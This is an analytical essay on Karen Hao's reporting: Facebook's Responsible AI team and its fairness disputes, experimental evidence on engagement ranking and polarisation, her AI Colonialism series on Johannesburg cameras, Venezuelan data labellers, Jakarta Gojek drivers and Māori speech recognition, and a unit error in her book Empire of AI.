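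Hao concluded that Facebook wanted protection from Republican complaints and from regulation. A spokesperson denied this and said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The meeting itself is well attested, but Hao inferred the motive largely from the timing. Speaking to Hickey, in *Karen Hao on Facebook's AI crisis*, she said she wasn't sure whether anyone had explicitly discussed the hashtag. (She also put the meeting about a week after Trump's tweet, where her article has three weeks.)

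There were good reasons to work on bias anyway. Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for it. The US housing department later accused the company of using race to decide who saw housing advertisements, and in 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, agreed to change how it delivered them. Hao's stronger complaint was about what the team left out. She went through a full list of Facebook's other projects on misinformation and polarisation and found that no team had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation.

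### Two meanings of fairness

The bias work also ran into a dispute about what "fair" meant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conservatives post 100 false items and liberals post 50, and a detector catches 80% of each group's. It flags 80 conservative items and misses 20, and it flags 40 liberal items and misses 10.

Under the Responsible AI team's guidelines, this result was fair, because a model should flag more posts from whichever side posts more misinformation, as judged by public consensus. But Hao reported that staff under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global policy, took fairness to mean that a model must not affect conservatives more than liberals. To satisfy them, engineers could cut the conservative flags to 40, but the detector would then miss 60 false conservative items instead of 20. Engineers could instead raise the liberal flags to 80, but liberals posted only 50 false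 items, so at least 30 of those flags would be wrong.

In general, if one side posts *a* false items and the other posts a smaller number, *b*, and the detector catches a share *r* of each, requiring an equal number of flags lowers the catch rate for the first side to *r* × *b*/*a*. The COMPAS article describes much the same conflict, and the two groups there also had different underlying rates.

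The policy staff's rule is a bad one, but the worry behind it was reasonable. A lopsided result could also mean that the detector was wrongly flagging true conservative posts, or that the people who labelled its training data were biased. To find out, Facebook would have had to check a sample of the flagged posts from each side. Instead, according to a former researcher, Kaplan's staff stopped engineers from deploying a detector for false medical claims that had clearly cut the audience of anti-vaccine campaigns, and demanded a change that would have made it useless. Hao wrote that this happened "countless other times". She had one anonymous source for the vaccine case, and supported the wider pattern with earlier reports in the *Washington Post*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. Kaplan's spokesperson said those reports described individual instances and mischaracterised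 them.

### Facebook's answer and the corrections

Facebook told Hao that it spread work on misinformation across the teams with the right expertise. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, had earlier told her that the company's best practice for an important new problem was to create a dedicated team. After publication, Schroepfer called the core narrative of Hao's article incorrect, though according to VentureBeat he didn't dispute any particular fact.

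In tweets collected by The Next Web (2021), Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, called the article "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He also argued that polarisation was rising only in the United States, where he blamed cable news and talk radio, and had fallen in many countries where people used Facebook just as much. The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared twelve wealthy countries over four decades, and their results partly support LeCun. Polarisation rose fastest in the United States and fell in six countries, but it also rose in five others.

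VentureBeat reported that Hao and her editor had reviewed the claims of inaccuracy and found no errors. By 25 March, however, the article listed two changes. One clarified when a manager had joined the company. The other corrected a suggestion that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow, the Responsible AI team's tool for measuring bias. His staff had used the idea of fairness to demand changes to models, but he had not used the tool. The correction does not affect the article's main charge, but the original wording had wrongly tied the policy staff's conduct to a tool that the Responsible AI team had built for another purpose.

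Gebru and Mitchell publicly supported the article. They knew the subject well, though after their own experience at Google they were hardly neutral.

### Congress and the leaked documents

Zuckerberg testified to the House of Representatives on 25 March 2021. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, cited "a recent investigative report" in which a former Facebook researcher said "study after study" had found that models that maximise engagement increase polarisation. Dingell didn't name the reporter, but *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (Ohlheiser, 2021) identified the report as Hao's.

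Dingell asked Zuckerberg whether he still believed that posts closer to breaking the rules got more engagement. According to the transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, he did not answer yes or no. He conceded that people might click on divisive material in the short term, but said that showing it to them would hurt the business over 10 or 20 years. He also said that Facebook had cut the time people spent watching viral videos by about 50 million hours a day, and that this had reduced engagement. That is a fair reply to Hao's claim that "everything" the company did came from Zuckerberg's desire for growth.

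For her next big story on Facebook, in September 2021, Hao published the findings of a 2019 internal report on troll farms, organised groups that run networks of pages to provoke or mislead people. Before the 2020 election, these groups, mostly in Eastern Europe, were reaching about 140 million Americans a month. Facebook's systems showed the posts to three-quarters of those people even though they had never followed any of the pages. Facebook said it had since developed new policies and taken action against such networks.

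That autumn Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of internal documents and testified to the Senate. Hao used her own March reporting to explain Haugen's criticism of ranking by engagement. An April 2020 memo that the *Wall Street Journal* described is the most useful document for judging Hao's account. Staff had proposed removing a part of the ranking formula that helped inflammatory posts spread. Zuckerberg accepted the change for political and health content, but according to the memo he would not extend it if that meant a material loss of engagement. This supports Hao's account of the company's priorities but shows that Facebook would sometimes accept some loss of engagement.

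Meta moved the Responsible AI team into another division in 2022 and broke up the team in November 2023, sending most of its members to work on generative AI products. The company said it would keep investing in responsible AI. Quiñonero had left by then, and later led the team at OpenAI that prepares for severe risks from its models.

### Does ranking by engagement polarise people?

Dingell repeated the claim that ranking by engagement promotes divisive posts and that seeing them makes people more polarised. There is good evidence for the first part. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one for about 800 users. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

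The second part is harder to establish. Andrew Guess and colleagues ran two large experiments with Meta during the 2020 election and published them in *Science* in 2023. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) and Germain Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) tested feeds on X, formerly Twitter. All four experiments assigned people at random.

| Experiment | Sample and length | Effect on polarisation |
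|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues: chronological feed instead of the usual one | 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, three months | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues: feed without reshared posts | About 23,400 Facebook users, three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer or more posts hostile to the other party or to democracy | 1,256 X users, ten days | About 2 points on a 100-point scale of feelings towards the other party, in the expected direction each way |
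| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithmic feed switched on or off | 4,965 X users, seven weeks | No significant change in feelings towards the other party |

The Facebook results are evidence against the strong version of the claim. The samples were big enough that an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would probably have shown up. The chronological feed reduced uncivil posts, as Hao's account would predict, and people spent much less time on the site. But it also showed them more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, so turning off the algorithm was not a simple solution to misinformation.

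These results are not conclusive. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had made dozens of emergency changes to its feed around the election, so the usual feed in the experiments probably contained less harmful content than normal. The experiments also lasted only three months, a short time for people who had used Facebook for years. And an experiment that changes some users' feeds can't measure how politicians and publishers behave when they know that angry posts get more attention.

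Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostile material people saw and found an effect they compared to about three years of change in American attitudes. However, they tested the kind of post that engagement ranking favours, not the ranking itself. When Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole algorithm, people became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, but they did not come to dislike the other party more. Switching it off did not reverse the shift, partly because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had shown them.

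The former researcher claimed that models showed users increasingly extreme views, whatever the issue. This went well beyond what outside experiments have found. He may have had better data, but Hao did not publish the internal studies, so readers cannot tell whether they compared users with a control group.

All of these experiments studied Americans, but the most serious case in Hao's article was Myanmar, where hate speech on Facebook helped to fuel the genocide of the Rohingya. She told Hickey it was "pretty awful" that Facebook filtered its worldwide efforts against misinformation through American interests. Her last major Facebook story that year, *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021), started in Myanmar. She reported that the two companies were paying millions of dollars to operators of clickbait pages. In 2015, legitimate media ran six of the ten websites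 with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar. By 2018, after Facebook had started sharing advertising revenue with publishers there, legitimate media ran none of the top ten.

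## The AI Colonialism series and the book that grew from it

Hao's last project for MIT Technology Review was the AI Colonialism series, which ran from 19 to 22 April 2022. She had already joined the *Wall Street Journal* by 31 March. The series consisted of an introduction and four reports, from South Africa, Venezuela, Indonesia and New Zealand. Hao wrote three of the reports with other journalists: Heidi Swart in South Africa, Andrea Paola Hernández in Venezuela and Nadine Freischlad on Indonesia. The MIT Knight Science Journalism Fellowship Program and the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting, supported the series.

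### The thesis and its sources

AI colonialism is the thesis that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns by taking data, labour and resources from poorer communities to enrich powerful ones. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, Hao wrote that empires seized land and enslaved people, while AI companies collect data on people's activities, movements and bodies and hire low-paid workers in insecure jobs. But she wrote that saying the industry repeats colonial violence would diminish the depth of past traumas.

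At the end of the introduction, Hao went further and wrote that AI "is impoverishing the communities and countries that don't have a say", and that these are the same places former empires impoverished. This causal claim needs much more evidence than a claim of resemblance would.

Hao credited *The Costs of Connection*, a 2019 book by Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, as a foundational text. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) stressed that they were using the word colonialism "not as a metaphor". On their account, companies route ordinary life through platforms that record it, then treat the records as a resource they can freely take, much as colonisers treated land. They expect this to contribute to a new stage of capitalism, as colonial profits contributed to industrial capitalism. It can happen to anyone with a phone, whether in London or Lagos. Hao concentrated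 on formerly colonised countries and also included badly paid labour in her account.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at DeepMind, wrote in *Decolonial AI* (2020) about "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Their examples include data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection. They wrote that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya before turning to Britain and the United States. But they acknowledged that labelling work brings economic development and flexibility, and warned against dividing the world too neatly into the powerful and the oppressed.

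In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, Birhane (2020) described corporations as the colonizing power, a role that older accounts of empire gave to governments. She was most concerned about dependence, and cited an estimate that Nigeria imported 90% of its software. She rejected the business model of large technology companies but not AI itself, and praised a Kenyan team's AI model for spotting disease in cassava plants.

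She took the cassava example from a 2019 article by Hao. Mohamed and colleagues had also cited Hao's reporting on prisoners who label data. All four reports in the series mention a "growing chorus of experts" who see colonial patterns in AI, and some of those experts had evidently read Hao's work. The borrowed facts are minor, but the scholarship and the journalism were not fully independent.

### Private cameras in Johannesburg

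Hao and Swart opened the series with *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (Pulitzer Center, 2022). It describes Vumacam, a company with more than 6,600 cameras, over 5,000 of them in Johannesburg. Vumacam rents the video feeds to police and private security firms, and in 2019 it charged 730 rand (about $50) a month per camera.

Software from another company, iSentry, analyzes 100 hours of footage from each camera to establish what is normal there, then flags anything unusual. Security staff see only the flagged clips and either dismiss them or pass them to a dispatcher. During the reporters' visit, the system flagged a man for running, a woman for texting in a hall and another woman for walking too close to a car, and the operator dismissed all three alerts.

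The system also reads number plates. Subscribers can put a plate on a shared watch list without first reporting a crime, and Vumacam deletes it after 48 hours if nobody has added a police case number. Subscribers' private lists have no such check, so a security firm could use one to track an innocent driver, though Hao and Swart found no case of this.

The "apartheid" in the headline refers to the divide between the mostly white residents who can afford the cameras and the mostly black people who are watched and have no say in them. Michael Kwet, a researcher at Yale Law School, compared the cameras to the passbooks that the apartheid government used to control black people's movements. Kwet had already made the case in Vice's *Smart CCTV Networks Are Driving an AI-Powered Apartheid in South Africa*, so the report largely adopted a source's thesis. The comparison is also strained, because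 the law made only black people carry passbooks, while a camera films everyone who passes. Any racial disparity would have to come from the software's errors or from whom the guards choose to stop, and Hao and Swart had no figures on stops.

Vumacam said its system could not carry out mass surveillance and called the activists' concerns "propaganda". It credited its cameras with helping to catch 97 vehicles and 85 people in one commercial district over seven months, but did not know how many of those people had been convicted. The crime was real, and thieves had stolen Swart's phone a few days before one of the interviews. Johannesburg's roads agency refused Vumacam new permits, arguing that the company would spy on the public. A judge ruled against the agency on the grounds that its job was to protect roads, and left the privacy question open.

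Vumacam is a South African company with mostly South African customers, which makes it an awkward example of colonialism. The best evidence for a colonial pattern came from an engineer at Axis, the Swedish company that supplies some of the cameras. The engineer told the reporters that South Africa is often where companies test AI developed in Europe and America. Mohamed and colleagues had described this practice.

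### Data labelling in Venezuela

Data labelling is the paid work of tagging images, text or sound so a model can learn from them. Demand jumped around 2017, when carmakers developing self-driving cars began asking for at least 99% accuracy. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the time, and many educated people with internet access needed dollars. By mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up three-quarters of their workers.

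In MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Hao and Hernández followed Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan who had studied oil and gas engineering and was living in Colombia. She worked for Appen, an online labelling platform. Her queue listed tasks, each with a price per unit, usually a few cents. Appen chose which tasks to show each worker based on location, speed and skill, and said it adjusted pay to the local minimum wage. Workers had seconds to claim a good task and could not withdraw less than $10.

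Fuentes averaged $70 a week at first. As more people joined and tasks became scarce, she earned only $6 to $8 some weeks, though she occasionally made $300 in a few hours. She once missed a $100 task while out on a walk, and after that she walked only on weekends. She left an alarm on overnight to wake her for new work. Appen once suspended her for "dishonest answers". It later admitted an administrative error but took months to restore her account.

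Scale AI recruited Venezuelans through a platform called Remotasks. Typically one worker labelled the data and another checked it, and pay depended on speed and accuracy. In 2020 Scale promoted a scheme with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. It stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week, cut the bonuses in early 2021 and closed the scheme that April. Workers said Scale had undercounted their hours and never sent their final payments. Scale said it had no record of outstanding payments.

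Hernández tried the work herself and earned 11 cents in two hours, which included a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each. According to Scale, workers in Venezuela averaged a little over 90 cents an hour, about 16 times her rate. Her test is good evidence of what a newcomer faced, but not of what experienced workers earned. The report's account of how the platforms treated people is stronger, because it draws on screenshots, training materials, a workers' chat server and a named source whom Appen had threatened.

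Three years later Fuentes was still doing clickwork. According to *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, she was 35 and competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents. One task was to judge whether an image was AI-generated.

### Gojek's drivers in Jakarta

Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, uses an algorithm to decide which driver gets each order. In *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (Pulitzer Center, 2022), Hao and Freischlad reported that the algorithm gave worse work to drivers who had been inactive, even if they had been ill. Kejo, a former bank teller, made 700,000 to 800,000 rupiah a day (about $48 to $56) through 2016. By 2022 he made at most 300,000 a day ($21), because Gojek had taken on more drivers and phased out bonuses during a price war with its rival Grab.

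Kejo considered himself lucky, and he had some reason to. At 300,000 rupiah a day, he would earn Jakarta's monthly minimum wage in 15 or 16 days, before paying for fuel and repairs. Gojek's parent company said that most drivers worked part-time, that their satisfaction was improving, and that it offered health insurance and sick pay.

Jakarta's drivers were unusually well organised. Motorbike taxi drivers had gathered at food stalls and street corners before the apps arrived, and they kept these "base camps" going, using them to swap ways to get around the algorithm. One driver, Kejo, went without work for a week, rejecting food orders until the app began sending him passengers. Others faked their location with unauthorised apps, one of which had more than half a million downloads.

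Drivers also won some concessions. After a campaign, Gojek began charging customers for parking at some malls and offices, a cost drivers had often paid themselves. Another drivers' group threatened to strike during the 2018 Asian Games, and the transport ministry agreed to recognise motorbike taxis, which until then had no legal status.

*Algorithmized Not Atomized* (Qadri, 2023) also traced the drivers' solidarity to older habits of mutual aid. Qadri had been one of Hao and Freischlad's main sources, so the paper develops their account more than it confirms it. The drivers' position remains weak, and Gojek can withdraw most of what it has conceded. *How Gojek Keeps Its Gig Riders Close* (Rumengan and Le, 2024) described the company's efforts to keep riders away from unions, and the Lowy Institute notes that companies still classify drivers as "partners" and so avoid an employer's duties.

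### Māori speech recognition

Hao wrote the last report alone, and it is the only one in which the people she describes build the AI themselves. *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (Pulitzer Center, 2022) is about Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station run by Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona. The station had decades of recordings in te reo, the Māori language, but British colonisation had left too few fluent speakers to transcribe them. From 1867 the law required schools to teach Māori children only in English, and schools beat children who spoke te reo. Hao wrote that the share of speakers fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, although the dates in Hickey's summary, 1913 and 1985, are about 70 years apart.

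A speech recognition model learns from audio paired with text. Producing these pairs normally requires transcribers, whom Te Hiku lacked, so the team started with the text. They compiled sentences that covered all the sounds of the language and asked people to read them aloud, which learners could do too. The group that recorded the most won $5,000. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totaling 310 hours of speech.

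Te Hiku used the recordings to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla and reached 86% accuracy. Lee later reported 92% accuracy in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article for Nvidia. If the two tests are comparable, the error rate fell by more than 40%.

Contributors still own their recordings, and Te Hiku looks after them as a *kaitiaki*, or guardian. It built its own website because uploading the archive to YouTube or Facebook would have let those companies use it as they liked. Outside data scientists have to ask before using the data. Te Hiku also wrote a licence for organisations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only in ways contributors consented to, and return any benefits to Māori people. When Hao was writing, no other organisation had used the licence, and she noted doubts about whether Te Hiku could enforce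 it.

Those doubts soon looked justified. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, some of it in te reo. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but their licence bound only those who had requested it. Whisper also weakened Hao's claim that large companies would support only the most common languages.

Te Hiku's approach may be hard to copy because te reo resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, and most Indigenous communities are much smaller. Te Hiku also relied on free software and public money. New Zealand's government funds Te Hiku's seven-year Papa Reo project, which builds language tools for smaller communities, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025).

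### Does "colonialism" explain more than "exploitation"?

People chose this work, and many were glad of it. Mike Volpi, an investor in Scale, argued that labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café beats pulling a rickshaw. Fuentes told Hao and Hernández, "I've survived because of this platform." In March 2022 Venezuela's minimum wage was about $30 a month. A worker earning Scale's average pay would have made that in 33 hours. The minimum has since fallen to $1.48 a month, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela*, though government bonuses are worth far more than the wage.

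Hao's claim that AI is impoverishing these communities has a serious problem. Venezuela was poor because its oil economy had collapsed, and Fuentes would have been poorer without Appen. The reports support the more modest claim that workers with few alternatives got a small share of what their work was worth and had no say in the terms.

Volpi's defence doesn't address the workers' other complaints, since a job can be better than pulling a rickshaw and still involve unpaid hours, missing wages and suspensions without a proper appeal. Better treatment is possible. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) describes a labelling company, DignifAI, that offers its staff psychological support, training and promotion. But Milagros Miceli, who studies companies that market themselves as ethical, told Hao and Hernández that these companies make up a tiny part of the market and have to compete with cheaper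 rivals.

In *Digital Bandung*, published in The Ideas Letter, the historian Quinn Slobodian points out that phones give people real pleasure and convenience, and that more than half of Americans own technology shares, often through their pensions. He suggests that many users are exploited but also benefit. This is a good argument against Couldry and Mejias, who count nearly everyone as colonised. It is weaker against Hao, because a data labeller in Caracas is unlikely to own technology shares through a pension.

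Slobodian also thinks that calling corporate power an empire "adds little analytically". Ordinary economics explains a lot here. In the standard model, an employer with power over wages pays workers a fraction *e*/(1 + *e*) of what their extra output earns it, where *e* is the percentage of its workforce it would lose by cutting pay by 1%. Workers get three-quarters if *e* is 3, but only a third if they have almost nowhere else to go and *e* is 0.5. After Uber bought the owner of Spare5 and restricted access to the platform, its Venezuelan workers had one fewer place to go and moved to Remotasks in large numbers. Scale later cut their bonuses, which one could predict from the model without knowing the history of the Spanish empire.

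In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), Couldry and Mejias had already answered critics who thought "data extractivism" was a good enough name and that colonialism without brutal violence was not colonialism. They argued that colonial methods had always varied, and that law and science had partly replaced force. They emphasized instead a lasting belief that a few people are entitled to the world's resources. That may describe how some companies talk about data, but if colonialism needs neither violence nor territory, it is hard to say which large, greedy industries the term excludes.

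Halpern, in a commentary on data and colonial history, recommends tracing how particular colonial institutions shaped particular present-day systems rather than drawing broad analogies between empires and platforms. By that standard, the New Zealand report is the best of the four because it traces a shortage of speech data to a colonial school law. The South African report also does well, showing that apartheid governments diverted the police to political work, private security companies filled the gap, and those companies now rent the cameras. The Indonesian report never mentions Dutch rule.

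Venezuela is the weakest case for the colonial argument. Florian Alexander Schmidt, who studies the labelling industry, called the timing of the crisis "a freak coincidence" and thought the work went there because of poverty combined with good infrastructure. Still, Scale had first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya, partly because people there speak excellent English, a legacy of American and British rule. Colonial history helps explain where the industry finds workers, but their pay depends mostly on their bargaining power.

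Slobodian criticizes the word "empire" but allows that it can rouse people to act. Such language has spread. In The Jakarta Post's *AI worsens the burden for Indonesia's female gig workers* (2026), a researcher uses "AI colonialism" in much the same sense as Hao to describe how platforms shift risk onto women.

### *Empire of AI*

Hao published *Empire of AI* in May 2025, and in its acknowledgments she credits the series with laying the groundwork for the book's thesis and title. The book combines a history of OpenAI, including her 2019 visit, with reporting from Kenya, Chile and elsewhere. Fuentes and Te Hiku reappear in it. Hao also extended the colonial analogy, arguing that besides taking data and labour, AI companies control much of the research on their own technology and justify their expansion as a mission to benefit humanity, as empires claimed to civilise the people they ruled.

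Between the series and the book, Hao helped the Pulitzer Center design the AI Spotlight Series, which trains journalists to report on AI. The program has separate courses for general reporters, specialists and editors, and is one of the few places where her influence on other reporters is easy to trace.

The book became a bestseller, and Tim Wu praised its reporting in the *New York Times*. Slobodian called it "tremendously insightful" but thought one of Hao's favourite lines, "when people rise, empires fall", was misleading, because empires fall for many reasons and often leave new problems behind. He would look instead to governments that build their own digital capacity and to workers who organise.

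The most damaging criticism was about the book's claim that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago in Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that this could not be right, and Hao published a correction in December. The book had treated the figure for the residents' water use as litres when it was in cubic metres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the ratio was 1,000 times too high.

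Simple arithmetic would have revealed the mistake. Google's plans allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or about 14.6 million litres a day. That is 166 litres per resident, a plausible amount for household use. For the original claim to be true, each resident would have had to drink, cook and wash with less than 0.17 litres a day, which is less than a full glass.

With the units corrected, the data centre could have used about as much water as everyone in Cerrillos. That is still a lot for a dry region, although 169 litres a second was a maximum and data centres usually use less than their permits allow. The correction does not affect the book's reporting on labour or OpenAI, and local people did fight the project, whose permit a Chilean court partly reversed in 2024. But the comparison was the book's most striking evidence that AI companies take resources from poorer communities, and, like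 the "five cars" estimate, it greatly overstated the environmental impact.
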